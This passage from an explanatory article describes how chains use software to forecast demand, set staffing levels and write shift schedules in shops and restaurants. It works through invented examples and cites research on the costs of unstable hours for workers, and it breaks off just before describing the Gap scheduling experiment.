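# Software that sets staffing, schedules and food preparation in service work

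## Which decisions managers hand to software, and how

Algorithmic management is the use of software for tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning, scheduling and evaluating work. The term comes from research on ride-hailing drivers, who get each job from a phone app, but chains of shops, restaurants, hotels and care homes now use similar software, largely for planning. The software predicts how busy a site will be and uses that prediction to calculate how many people a shift needs, who should work it and at what hours, and how much food the kitchen should have ready.

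Running a restaurant shift involves four decisions: how many staff work, which ones, when, and how much food to prepare. In an invented example, a burger restaurant with thirty employees has eight at work at six o'clock on a Friday evening. Two started at half past four and the others at a quarter past five, and the first break is at seven. A screen over the grill shows a target of twenty-four cooked patties for the warming cabinet. The evening's chicken came out of the freezer on Thursday, so somebody had to decide the quantity a day ahead. A manager who knew the local Fridays once made all these decisions with a pencil. In a chain that has bought the software, the manager opens a screen that may already show an answer for each one.

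When one system covers all four decisions, it starts each from the same demand forecast, a prediction of customers, sales or orders for a given hour or day. If the forecast for six o'clock is a third too low, the restaurant will have too few workers and too few burgers that hour.

### From headquarters to the worker's phone

The manager who opens that screen seldom chose the program. In most chains headquarters did, and it usually also sets two numbers that bind every site: the labour standard, which is the working time the software allows for one task or one customer, and the labour budget, which is the hours or wages a site may use in a period. Headquarters can compare all its sites, but it often cannot look inside the program, because it bought the program from a vendor. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) points out that an employer who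 gets its algorithms from an outside supplier has less room to adjust them and less chance of understanding how they work. The vendor knows the code and decides which settings its clients get, but it does not know about local events such as a Friday football match at a nearby school.

Many fast-food restaurants are run by franchisees, independent businesses that pay to operate under the chain's name and usually employ the staff. The scholar David Weil has argued that information technology lets firms enforce their standards on work done by people they do not employ, and he counts franchising as one way of doing this. Wood (2021) suggests in *Algorithmic Management* that algorithmic management may speed the growth of such arrangements. How much a franchisee can set depends on its contract with the chain. One may choose its own scheduling program, while another uses the chain's system with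 the labour standards already in it.

The store manager sees a forecast and a draft schedule, though not necessarily the calculation behind them, and supplies information the program lacks, such as who is ill, who has exams and when the fair is in town. Workers see less than managers. In *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public websites of 38 scheduling products. For managers, they list demand forecasts, break planning, recommended shifts and warnings about rule violations. For workers, they list shift swapping, messages and personal notes on shifts, but not a view of the forecast behind the schedule.

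Adrian Ugalde, a former Target employee, told the journalist Brigid Schulte in an interview for Washington Monthly that "a computer decides when I work". Bob Clements, who heads a consultancy specialising in these systems, told her that the retailer is responsible for the configuration, which determines what the software does. Both descriptions can be true of the same schedule, but Ugalde had no way to see the settings Clements was talking about.

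### Three degrees of delegation

How much a manager has handed over depends on whether the program's output needs the manager's approval and whether the manager can change it. When the least is handed over, the software suggests a number or a draft, and nobody gets a shift until a manager acts. When more is handed over, the output takes effect unless someone changes it. The schedule goes to the staff's phones at a set hour, whether or not the manager has corrected it. When the most is handed over, nobody on site can change the output, and a store manager who disagrees has to persuade headquarters or the vendor.

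When software goes from suggesting a schedule to setting one that stands unless the manager changes it, the manager keeps the same power to edit, so the change is easy to underrate. But a manager who is too busy to look at a suggestion still has to write a schedule, whereas a standing schedule takes effect without review. The records may then look the same as if the manager had studied the schedule and agreed.

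Wood proposes a similar scale, adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' 2014 classification of self-driving vehicles. Under what he calls algorithmic assistance, managers use their own judgement to review, ignore or overrule the system. Under partial automation, the system runs without human input unless a manager chooses to step in. Under full automation, no manager could intervene, and he regards this as an ideal type that may never be practical. A schedule that the store cannot edit falls well short of full automation, since someone at headquarters can still open it for editing.

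The same product can operate at any of the three degrees. Wood describes Percolata, which around 40 retailers reportedly used, including Uniqlo and 7-Eleven. It predicts demand from past sales, weather forecasts, public holidays, promotions, online traffic and sensors in the shop, and aims to find the best mix of workers for every 15 minutes of the day. It can write the schedule automatically, but the company says store managers often use only the demand predictions and write the schedule by hand, which makes Percolata an adviser. If a chain turned on automatic scheduling and let managers edit the result, the software's schedule would stand unless someone changed it. If the chain then withdrew editing rights from every account below headquarters, nobody in the shop could move a shift, even though the forecast and the code would be the same as before.

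Jarrahi and colleagues treat applying an algorithm's suggestions automatically as an organisational choice, separate from the choice to buy the algorithm. Schulte reports that companies in Australia, Britain and continental Europe use some of the same scheduling programs as American companies, but configure them to fit stricter labour law. An outsider can therefore learn little from a product's name or list of features about who makes the decisions in a given restaurant.

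A manager can have the right to change a schedule but no practical freedom to do so. Lynn and colleagues interviewed 38 people between November 2022 and August 2023, including seven who used software to schedule staff in shops and restaurants. Three of the seven said inflexible staffing limits dictated their decisions. Worker advocates in the same study partly blamed managers' own incentives, since low labour costs improve a manager's performance figures and pay. David Sciaudone, who used to manage a Sears automotive centre in Connecticut, told Schulte that his superiors screamed at him over the phone and threatened his job if he did not get under budget. He could decide whom to send home when the garage was slow, but he could hardly keep everyone on.

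These few accounts cannot show how common such pressure is, but they fit Jarrahi and colleagues' point that automated scheduling strengthens management as a whole against workers. It can also weaken individual managers, who now carry out decisions they used to shape.

### From the stopwatch to the language model

The labour standard is much older than the computer. From the 1880s, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had factory jobs timed with a stopwatch, split them into small motions, and set how long each should take. Employers could then work out how many people a given output required and which workers were slow. A restaurant program that allows a set number of seconds for each order uses the same arithmetic. *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, which draws on case studies from six sectors, including retail, identifies big data and cloud computing as the break with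 the past, because they let firms collect far more data on work processes and individual workers than before.

According to Schulte, scheduling programs reached many American retail and service companies around the 2008 recession, as these employers were moving from mostly full-time to mostly part-time staff. The programs belong to a category the trade calls workforce management software, which forecasts demand, sets staffing, writes schedules and records hours. Kronos was one of the best known, and a study of two US retailers, summarised by Wood, found that it combined staff records with customer traffic and the weather to schedule workers automatically. Having more part-timers with open availability gave such a program more ways to fill a schedule, so the changes in employment and software reinforced each other. It is hard to say how much of the resulting instability either would have caused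 alone.

Scheduling software drew public attention in 2014, when the New York Times published Jodi Kantor's report on its use at Starbucks. Lynn and colleagues recall a mother in that report who felt her schedule controlled her life, including her education and childcare. From 2015, several US cities and one state passed Fair Workweek laws, which require advance notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes.

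Machine learning then changed the forecasts. Older programs largely applied formulas written by people, such as last year's sales for the same week plus a few per cent. A machine-learning program fits its own rules to past records and can use many more inputs. Lynn and colleagues, citing earlier research, argue that these advances made work schedules less certain. This is plausible, since a forecast that changes with the weather gives managers a new reason to add or cut shifts, but a chain could also use the better forecast to finalise schedules earlier. Susan Lambert, a University of Chicago professor whom Schulte interviewed, traces much of the instability to tight labour budgets and to events the software didn't account for, such as sudden deliveries, last-minute promotions and visits from executives.

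The newest tool is the language-model assistant, a chatbot that a manager can ask for a draft schedule or a summary of the week. Some vendors and researchers have moved on to language-model agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves using tools such as email or a scheduling system. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in the 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 30% of workers had used an AI tool for work in the previous twelve months, but only 6% of those in elementary occupations, a group that includes cleaners and kitchen helpers, had done so. The question covered AI tools of every kind, so these figures do not measure the use of scheduling assistants. They are also a minimum for today, because the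 report describes use as rising rapidly.

### How common it is

Researchers quote a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Lynn and colleagues report that 74% of the managers said their firms used software for managerial tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives national rates of 90% in the United States, 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The simple average of these rates is 74%.

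A manager counted towards that figure if the firm had at least one of fifteen kinds of tool, including tools that allocate work schedules, track working time or location, set targets, or keep a leaderboard of performance. The definition also includes tools that only collect data on workers, so an electronic time clock could be enough. The OECD attributes the high rates to this breadth. Wood uses the term far more narrowly, for automated systems that direct, evaluate and discipline a workforce all at once. In 2021 he found them fully in place only at driving and delivery platforms and at logistics firms such as Amazon. By his standard, the burger restaurant with a scheduling program has only partly automated its management. Comparing two figures on algorithmic management therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

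Surveys of workers measure automated scheduling more directly, and their figures are lower. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a representative survey of 1,273 US workers in 2024, of whom 34% said that an automated system assigned their schedules and 32% that one assigned their tasks. In the European survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, 24% of workers had their working time allocated automatically. The figures of 90% for American managers and 34% for American workers can both be correct, because a firm may have a scheduling tool that only some of its sites use, and many of the managers' firms will have been counted for using some other tool.

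Workers may also not know that software assigns their schedules and tasks. The American survey found union members 82% more likely than other workers to report that a system regularly did so. Their employers may automate more, or union contracts may require employers to disclose the software, which helps members recognise it. Equitable Growth leaves both explanations open. If disclosure is the reason, surveys of workers undercount the software's use wherever employers haven't told staff about it.

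The gaps are even wider for service work. These percentages cover all sectors together, including offices, so they can't be used to work out how many of the 25 million US service workers counted by The Shift Project, a research programme at Harvard, get their hours from a program. The OECD's list of fifteen uses has no entry for the number of people a shift needs or the amount of food a kitchen prepares, which are two of the four decisions behind the Friday shift. Knowing that a firm uses software also doesn't establish whether the software advises the store manager, makes decisions that stand unless someone changes them, or gives the manager no say.

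The OECD also found that some 60% of managers who use such tools believed their own decisions had improved, though this was a self-assessment rather than a measurement of the decisions. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

If a burger restaurant needed ten people on Friday and had eight, responsibility could lie with the headquarters that set the labour budget, the vendor whose software made the forecast, the franchisee that employs the staff, or the manager who left the draft schedule unchanged. Headquarters can follow the manager's edits and the workers' hours, while the workers see only their own shifts. The error is also hard to find and fix if the customers who gave up on the queue left no trace in the sales data that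 the software will use to forecast next Friday.

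## How software decides how many staff a shift needs

To decide how many staff a shift needs, the software forecasts how many customers will come and multiplies that number by the minutes each one takes. It then adds the time for work that staff must do however few customers come, and divides the total by the minutes one person can work during the shift. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to get right.

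### From past Fridays to a headcount

The forecast usually starts from figures for the same hour on similar past days. For *The Future of Retail Grocery Store Labor*, Fisher and Gallino (2022) interviewed executives at 15 leading grocery retailers in the Americas, Europe and Australia. Most of these companies averaged past figures for the same day of the week, then adjusted the average for special events.

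On past Fridays, the front counter of the invented burger restaurant served an average of 80 customers between six and seven. A football match at the nearby school usually raises that by a quarter, to 100, and rain usually keeps a tenth away, so the forecast for a rainy match night is 90. A machine-learning program estimates such effects together from the records, and its estimates might show that rain matters less on match nights.

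Forecasts also get less accurate the further ahead they are made. *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*, by Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan, used a year of hourly records from 41 shops of a clothing chain to estimate how many staff a shop would lack because of forecast errors alone. The shortfall was about 5% of the staff needed when the forecast was made one week ahead, and about 18% when it was made three weeks ahead.

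The next step turns customers into work:

work minutes = customers × labour standard + fixed tasks

Fixed tasks are jobs that don't depend on how many people come, such as wiping down the counter and refilling the drinks machine. Suppose the labour standard is 1.6 minutes per customer and the fixed tasks take 24 minutes each hour. Ninety customers in an hour require 144 minutes of work, or 168 with the fixed tasks. One worker supplies 60 minutes in an hour, so the counter needs 2.8 workers, which the software rounds up to 3. In a care home, the calculation uses residents and the help each one needs instead of customers, as in the staffing system of the American chain Brookdale. A full program repeats the calculation for every hour and every kind of work before it assigns anyone a shift.

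If each customer actually takes 2.0 minutes, the same hour requires 204 minutes of work, or 3.4 workers, so the counter needs 4. Even though the forecast of ninety customers was correct, the counter is one person short because the standard was 24 seconds too low per customer.

The companies that Fisher and Gallino interviewed set these standards in different ways. One kept 2,500 of them, based on filming and timing tasks, such as baking a cake, under laboratory conditions. It allowed for cakes that would not sell and items that cashiers would have to scan twice. Another simply assumed that a cashier scans 25 items a minute. A third had built 400 standards by adding up the times for small steps, such as fetching the bread and fetching the meat for a sandwich. It later cut the list to 100 and timed its staff making whole sandwiches, which it found simpler and more accurate.

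Adding up the steps in a task can miss the time a worker spends walking between them or answering a customer's question, so a more detailed standard isn't necessarily a better one. A single standard for the whole chain can also be wrong for a shop with an awkward layout, and some of the retailers set separate standards for such shops.

### Customers who leave no record

A standard that is too low can also reduce the forecast. Suppose the restaurant's chain grants labour by the minute, so the counter gets exactly 168 minutes, which is two people for the full hour and a third for 48 minutes. Fixed tasks use 24 of those minutes. The remaining 144 are enough to serve 72 customers at 2.0 minutes each, and the other 18 people see the queue and leave. The till records only the 72 who were served, which can lower later forecasts based on its records.

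If the software uses last week's count as next week's forecast, its forecast is 72 people and it allots 139.2 minutes. After the fixed tasks, that leaves enough time to serve 57.6 people. Each week's count is 80% of the one before, because the standard of 1.6 minutes is 80% of the true time, even though ninety people still come every Friday. The table compares this decline with what happens when the software rounds up to whole workers.

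| Week | Forecast, labour by the minute | Customers served | Forecast, whole workers | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 72 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 72 | 57.6 | 78 | 78 |
| 3 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78 | 78 |

The number of customers stops falling at 78 because the software rounds up the number of workers. Three workers have 180 minutes between them, and the 156 minutes left after the fixed tasks are enough to serve 78 customers. By the software's standard, 78 customers need 2.48 workers, which it again rounds up to 3.

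Checking the forecast against the till wouldn't reveal the shortage in either case. When the chain grants labour by the minute, the forecast is too high every week, and an analyst might conclude that the counter has too many staff. When it grants labour in whole workers, the forecast and the till count are both 78 from the second week on, even though twelve people leave unserved every Friday.

Rounding to whole workers reduces this error less in a large shop than at a small counter. In a shop with 900 customers and 240 fixed minutes, the recorded count still falls to 720 after one cycle and 600 after two.

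The example assumes that the same number of people turn up each week and that those who can't be served leave at once. It also assumes that staff do the fixed tasks first and then work without a pause, and that the forecast copies the last count and no manager changes it. Real shops differ on all these points, so the figures show how a decline can happen but don't predict how fast any chain would lose customers. A forecast that averages several weeks would fall more slowly, and a manager who sees the queue may raise it by hand. If staff skip the fixed tasks to deal with the queue, they serve 84 people in the first week instead of 72, and the decline levels off at 60. Staff may also rush and serve each customer in 1.6 minutes, which makes the standard look correct in the records.

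Chuang, Oliva and Perdikaki point out in *Traffic-Based Labor Planning in Retail Stores* that a shop's past sales don't record demand from people who meant to buy but found nobody to help them. They cite interviews with American shoppers suggesting that shops lose 6% of all shoppers because no sales assistant is available.

Their remedy is to plan from door counters, which record everyone who walks in. The counters matter most in clothing shops, where most visitors buy nothing. In the shops that Mani and colleagues studied, about 16% of weekday visitors bought something in quiet hours and about 14% in busy ones. But a door counter doesn't distinguish customers who gave up from those who were only looking, and it misses anyone who saw the queue through the window and walked on.

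Stock records have a similar gap. *Managing the Impact of Fitting Room Traffic on Retail Sales* links crowded fitting rooms to phantom stockouts, where an item is in the shop but customers can't find it. A jacket left in a fitting room counts as in stock, so in the records it looks as if nobody wanted it.

### Why staff need spare time

In the original calculation, three workers have 180 minutes for 168 minutes of work, so they are busy 93% of the time. That leaves little slack when customers arrive in clumps. If 60 of the 90 customers come in the first half-hour, serving them takes 96 minutes even at the optimistic standard, and the three workers have only 90 minutes between them.

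Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes how quickly waits grow as a till gets busier. For one till, the average wait is the average service time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the till is in use. This assumes that customers arrive at random, service times vary widely and nobody leaves the queue. Suppose each customer takes two minutes on average. At 15 customers an hour, the till is in use half the time and the average wait is 2 minutes. At 24 an hour the wait is 8 minutes, and at 27, an increase of an eighth in the workload, it is 18 minutes.

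The wait grows steeply because a cashier can't save idle minutes for later. When the till is nearly always in use, a queue clears slowly, and more customers arrive before it has gone. Customers wait less when several workers serve one shared queue than they do at a single till that is equally busy, but the shared queue also grows steeply as the workers approach full use.

Average workload is an even poorer guide to staffing over a whole day. In the clothing shops that Mani and colleagues studied, almost 60% of the day's visitors came within three hours. A shop could have enough staff hours for the day's total and still be badly understaffed in those three hours, with staff idle the rest of the day.

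Call centres and hospitals often use a rule that adds spare staff in proportion to the square root of the workload. If a counter with work for four people needs two spare, one with work for sixteen needs four spare. A small café therefore needs more spare staff relative to its workload than a large supermarket, and a chain that adds the same percentage everywhere will give the café too few.

Fisher and Gallino describe a retailer that staffs for the high end of the next day's forecast. A few hours into the day, once the weather is known, it has a much better estimate of how many people it needs. If too many are at work, it texts everyone working in the shop an offer to go home early, and enough people have always accepted. The company avoids long queues, and the workers who leave have chosen to give up the hours.

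### Budgets from sales and budgets from tasks

At most chains, headquarters also sets a labour budget that limits the calculation. Two or three of the 15 grocery retailers set this budget as the same percentage of forecast sales for every shop. They argued that this is simple and that most of the work grows with the number of customers.

Other retailers objected with an example about wine. If one shop sells 100 bottles at $10 and another sells 100 at $20, the work is the same, but a labour budget of 10% of sales gives the first shop $100 and the second $200. Similarly, if a shop halves a price in a promotion and sells twice as many bottles, staff have twice as many to shelve and scan, but the labour budget stays the same.

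More of the grocers built the budget up from tasks, using the same method as the counter calculation. They forecast the volume of each kind of work, such as checkout, restocking and cleaning, and multiplied it by the time one unit takes. One retailer thought this too complicated to do for every activity, so it forecast only checkout, restocking and shelf tidying, which made up 60% of its labour, and assumed the rest would rise and fall with them. Another divided its labour into a fixed part, which a shop needs even with no customers, and a part that depends on how many customers visit each department.

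A budget built from tasks avoids the wine problem, but it still depends on the forecast and the labour standards. A budget set as a percentage of sales needs no labour standards, but if a shop sells less because of its queues, it gets less money for staff.

It is unclear which method is more common across retail. *Setting Retail Staffing Levels* (2021), which Fisher and Gallino wrote with Serguei Netessine, reports that retailers most commonly set staffing budgets in proportion to forecast revenue. The grocers they interviewed were large, well-run companies whose staff spend nearly all their time on tasks, so these companies had more reason than most retailers to base staffing on the minutes each task takes.

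### What happens when shops change their staffing

A chain can't find out what an extra worker is worth by comparing shops that have many staff with shops that have few. Chains schedule more people where they expect to sell more, so staff and sales rise together even if the extra people add nothing. An earlier study by Marshall Fisher, Netessine and Krishnan, reported in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, has this weakness. It found that an extra dollar of payroll was associated with $4 to $28 more in sales, depending on the shop, but some of the extra sales may reflect where the retailer chose to put its staff.

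Fisher, Gallino and Netessine avoided the problem by studying random gaps between planned and actual staffing. If an employee fails to turn up at the last minute, the shop is short-staffed for a reason unrelated to expected sales, and the day's revenue gives an idea of what that person would have added. The researchers estimated this effect for each shop of a large specialty retailer and checked the estimates by changing staffing in a few test shops. The retailer then applied the new staffing levels across the chain.

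Revenue rose by 4.5% over six months in 168 shops. Profit rose by the equivalent of nearly $7.4 million a year, after the cost of the additional labour. The effect varied greatly from shop to shop. Shops with high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers stood to gain most from relatively more labour. Netessine told Knowledge at Wharton that an extra dollar of labour has a negative effect in some stores, but that adding staff usually pays because retailers have been cutting staff for years.

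This is the most direct evidence on staffing levels, but it comes from one retailer. A rollout across a chain is weaker evidence than a comparison between shops picked at random, since prices, products and the economy can change in the same six months. An unexpected absence disrupts everyone else's work, so it may reduce sales more than a planned cut in staff of the same size, which is one reason the test shops mattered. The result may not apply to supermarkets, where staff rarely advise customers, so an extra person would have to raise sales through fuller shelves and shorter queues.

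Mani and colleagues studied understaffing in a chain of shops without changing anyone's shifts. They modelled how each shop normally staffed for a given number of visitors, and counted an hour as understaffed if fewer people were at work than the model predicted. By this measure, 40% of all weekday hours and 65% of those in the three-hour peak were understaffed. They estimated that ending understaffing at the peak would have raised sales in those hours by 8.6% and the chain's profit by 7%. The estimated profit gain fell to about 4.5% if managers had to rely on a forecast made a week ahead, and a longer minimum shift also reduced it.

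The benchmark came from the managers' own habits, so it measures departures from normal staffing but not whether normal staffing was enough. By the same measure, the shops were overstaffed in another 40% of weekday hours, usually by only one person, while in understaffed hours they were usually short by two. The shops did sell to a smaller share of visitors in the hours the model marked as understaffed, which makes it more likely that the shortages were real.

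Chuang and colleagues calculated what would happen if a chain planned its weekly staffing from door counts. According to a news release from MIT Sloan, where Oliva was a visiting professor, sales could rise by about 10%. That figure also comes from a model, and no shop changed its staffing to test it. It adds little independent support to the other estimate because the two studies probably used the same company. Both describe a women's clothing chain with just over 200 shops and door counters in 60 of them.

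Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that sales rose by 3.3% in a randomised experiment at the clothing retailer Gap. Gap introduced several measures at once to improve schedules, so the result can't be used to work out how much one more person on a shift adds to sales.

### How the budget limits the schedule

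In most of the grocery chains, headquarters gave each shop a monthly payroll budget, and the store manager divided it among the hours of the week and the people available. A few planned by the week, and one set its budgets annually and updated them quarterly. Once the budget is fixed, better scheduling can only move the hours around. If the tasks in a shop need 400 hours a week and the budget pays for 360, the shop will be 40 hours short however the software arranges the schedule.

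Fisher and Gallino heard of finance departments cutting the budget by some percentage after the operations team had timed the work, forecast the volumes and consulted the shops. At one retailer, finance called this its "productivity initiative". The amount of work stayed the same, so shops skipped jobs that could wait, such as cleaning.

The two researchers trace the practice at listed companies to quarterly profit targets. With three weeks left in a quarter, store labour is one of the few costs a company can still reduce. The saving appears in the accounts immediately, but customers may take longer than three weeks to stop coming to a dirty shop. When they do stop, few companies know enough about how staffing affects sales to connect the loss with the cut.

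Some of the retailers let store managers argue for a larger budget, and a manager's bonus could then rise or fall depending on whether the extra business appeared. If the manager of the burger counter got a fourth worker, the recorded count would rise from 78 back to 90, because four people can serve everyone who comes. But to get that worker, she would have to risk part of her pay on customers who don't appear in any report.

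The timing of a payroll budget matters as well as its size. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes an experiment at a women's clothing chain, where randomly selected shops posted schedules for four weeks at a time. Employees in these shops found their hours no more predictable than employees elsewhere did. Managers had often changed the posted schedules, which they blamed on late news from headquarters about payroll hours, sales promotions and deliveries. One said that getting the whole month's payroll at once was "the number one factor" in giving workers notice.

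A visit from executives can also disrupt a schedule. One manager at Gap had four days' notice of one and had to add 100 to 150 hours to get the shop ready.

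## How software writes the schedule, and what unstable hours cost

Once the software has a headcount for every hour, many chains use a schedule optimiser to assign workers to those hours. This program searches for the cheapest set of shifts that meets the staffing need and follows the rules in its settings.

### The problem in words and symbols

The teaching page *Store Labour Scheduling* treats a schedule as a long list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of a worker with a possible shift. Let x(w,s) be 1 if worker w gets shift s, and 0 if not. If c(w) is the worker's hourly wage and h(s) the length of the shift in hours, the program looks for the lowest possible

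wage bill = sum of c(w) × h(s) × x(w,s) over all workers and shifts

The schedule must also meet several conditions. In the table, d(t) is the number of people needed in hour t.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Enough staff in every hour | the sum of x(w,s), over all workers and all shifts that include hour t, is at least d(t) |
| Enough staff with a given skill | the same sum, counting only workers who have the skill, is at least the number needed |
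| Availability | x(w,s) = 0 if worker w cannot work shift s |
| Weekly hours | the sum of h(s) × x(w,s) for each worker lies between a minimum and a maximum |
| Rest | x(w,s) + x(w,r) ≤ 1 if shifts s and r are less than 11 hours apart |

The program rejects any schedule that breaks a hard constraint, however much money it would save. It can override a preference, which it treats as a penalty added to the schedule's calculated cost. If a chain sets a $10 penalty for each shift shorter than six hours, the program will still use a short shift when doing so saves more than $10. Nobody pays the penalty, which only affects which schedule the program chooses.

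A chain can often choose which form a rule takes. It can ban short rests between shifts or have the program penalize schedules that include them. If it does neither, the program treats a short rest and a long one as equally good.

No program can check every possible schedule. With thirty employees and six choices each per day (five possible shifts or a day off), the number of possible weekly schedules has 164 digits. Some programs use mathematical methods that rule out whole groups of schedules at once. Others take shortcuts, such as giving each uncovered hour to the cheapest available worker and then trying swaps, which usually produces a good schedule but not always the cheapest.

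Sometimes no schedule meets every condition, most obviously when the labour budget is too small for the headcount, and one condition has to be relaxed. At Gap, the budget was fixed. Williams, Lambert and colleagues explain in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018) that the program took the number of hours from the budget and filled them with whoever was available.

### Nine short shifts or five long ones

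Suppose a café's software divides its twelve-hour day into three four-hour blocks. The first block needs two workers, the second needs four, and the third needs three. Everyone earns $15 an hour.

With four-hour shifts, the café needs 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 shifts, or 36 hours. With eight-hour shifts, each person covers two neighbouring blocks. Two people must work the first and middle blocks, and three must work the middle and last, which makes five shifts, or 40 hours. All five work the middle block, which needs only four people, so the café pays for four more hours than forecast demand requires.

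The optimiser picks the schedule with nine short shifts because it costs $60 less than the other. The last column of the table adds a penalty of $10 for each short shift.

| Schedule | Shifts | Hours | Wages | Wages and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour shifts only | 9 | 36 | $540 | $630 |
| Eight-hour shifts only | 5 | 40 | $600 | $600 |
| Four eight-hour shifts and one four-hour shift | 5 | 36 | $540 | $550 |

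Any penalty above $6.67 makes the five long shifts cheaper than the nine short ones. But if the program can mix shift lengths, it can cover the day with five people and still use only 36 hours. This mixed schedule costs the same in wages as the nine short shifts, so without a penalty the result may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program tries them. A penalty of even one cent would make the mixed schedule cheaper.

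The café spends $540 on wages under either schedule, but one has nine people travelling to work for $60 each, while the other has four people earning $120 each and one earning $60.

### Clopenings and changing weeks

A clopening is a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning. Suppose the burger restaurant closes at eleven on Friday night and a shift leader has to open it at seven on Saturday. Ana, who is closing on Friday, earns $17 an hour and Ben earns $19, and both have said they are available. The eight-hour opening shift would cost $136 with Ana and $152 with Ben.

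The optimiser gives the shift to Ana, which leaves her eight hours to get home, sleep and come back. A $10 penalty for a clopening would not change this, because the clopening saves $16, but a $20 penalty or a hard rule requiring 11 hours of rest would.

Hours that change from week to week arise in much the same way. The program solves a new problem each week, and last week's schedule doesn't affect the result unless someone has included it. If the café's middle block needs five people next Tuesday instead of four, one extra shift would be enough, and everyone else could keep their hours. But many other schedules cost the same, and a program that only adds up wages may produce any of them. A small penalty for each shift that differs from last week's would keep most people's hours the same.

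A shop can therefore vary its total staffing while giving most workers steady hours. Lu, Du and Peng (2022) make this distinction in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, and also separate consistency from predictability. A schedule is consistent if a person works the same days and times each week, and predictable if the person learns of it well in advance. An erratic schedule posted three weeks early is predictable but inconsistent.

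At Gap, managers could not copy one week's schedule into the next without overriding the program. The program gave hours to full-time staff first and spread the rest over part-timers, who had usually offered to work more hours than they received. Employees could generally block times when they couldn't work, but often had no control over which of the remaining times they got.

### Changes on the day

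A posted schedule can still change when the forecast changes. The restaurant has scheduled three people at the counter for the 90 customers it expects between six and seven on Friday. If heavy rain cuts the forecast to 60, the formula gives 60 × 1.6 + 24 = 120 minutes of work, exactly enough for two people. The manager can save an hour's wages by sending the third home. If the forecast rises to 110 instead, the counter needs 200 minutes of work and a fourth person, so the manager calls someone in or asks an afternoon worker to stay.

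A worker who is sent home loses the pay and has already spent the bus fare, and neither loss appears in the wage bill. An on-call shift is even less certain. The worker keeps the time free, learns a few hours beforehand whether there is any work, and usually earns nothing if there isn't.

Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, measured last-minute schedule changes for nearly a million employees at small American shops, cafés and restaurants, using records from Homebase, which provides payroll and scheduling tools. She compared the hours on each worker's schedule one day before a shift with the hours the person worked. The two typically differed by more than an hour a week. The lowest-paid workers tended to work fewer hours than scheduled, and the highest-paid tended to work more.

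The difference grew by 4 to 35% on rainy days and by 1 to 15% on unusually hot or cold ones. Businesses don't control the weather, so this is good evidence that they change people's hours because business is slow.

Farkas also studied large minimum-wage increases in eight states between 2017 and 2022, and found that the gap between scheduled and worked hours widened by about 45 minutes a week afterwards. The optimiser's arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a restaurant counts the harm of sending someone home two hours early as $35. At $15 an hour, sending the worker home saves $30, so the worker stays. At $20 an hour, it saves $40, so the worker goes home. A manager at a small café faces the same incentive, even without software.

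### What unstable hours do to workers

Much of the evidence about workers comes from surveys by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett, who direct The Shift Project. *Uncertain Time* (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2019) used the project's repeated surveys of 1,725 hourly workers in retail and food service to link short notice and on-call shifts to people leaving their jobs. According to Lu and colleagues, Schneider and Harknett found in 2019 that unpredictable and inconsistent schedules contributed much more to poor health than low wages did.

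Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules and their well-being* reports that a typical retail worker who did not work clopenings had a 67% chance of sleeping badly, compared with 75% for a similar worker who did. Workers whose employers cancelled shifts had a 65% predicted chance of psychological distress, and workers with more notice of their schedules were happier.

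These are correlations, and the high baseline for sleep shows that most of these workers would sleep badly even without clopenings. The comparison adjusts for differences the survey measured, but a badly run shop may schedule more clopenings and also have a harsher manager. A worker who is already unwell may miss shifts and then get worse ones. Surveying the same people again helps establish that the bad schedule came before the resignation, but a bad manager could still have caused both.

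To test whether people with unstable hours had chosen them, Farkas followed workers who moved from one business to another. She found that how unpredictable their hours were depended mainly on the business. She also cites data from The Shift Project in 2024, in which 66% of service workers said they would prefer a more stable schedule.

Her records also show that most people worked three or four days a week, but over a month those days fell on at least six different days of the week. Someone arranging childcare or a second job would have to keep nearly the whole week free. Farkas trained a machine-learning program to predict each worker's next day from past schedules, wages, company characteristics and recent weather. Its predictions were still off by about 20% of typical hours.

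She roughly estimates that, after a minimum-wage increase, the extra last-minute changes cost a worker $1 to $2 a week, or 10 to 22% of the gain from the higher wage. Including the larger week-to-week swings in hours raises the cost to $13 to $30 a week, which is more than the gain. This second estimate is much less certain than her counts of hours because it depends heavily on the dollar value placed on an hour of uncertainty.

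Causal evidence about health is more limited than survey evidence. Farkas cites a 2021 study by Ananat and Gassman-Pines, which found that unpredictable schedules worsen workers' mood and sleep, particularly for parents. Her own natural experiments show what makes hours unstable, but they do not measure illness or sleep.

### The Gap experiment

The strongest evidence on how scheduling affects stores comes from an experiment that Williams and colleagues ran at 28 Gap shops around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 25 shops either to change their scheduling or to carry on as before. The other three had already tried the changes and stayed in the treatment group, bringing the totals to 19 treatment shops and 9 control shops.

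Gap had just told all its American shops to post schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. Both groups did so, which means the experiment measures only what five further changes added:

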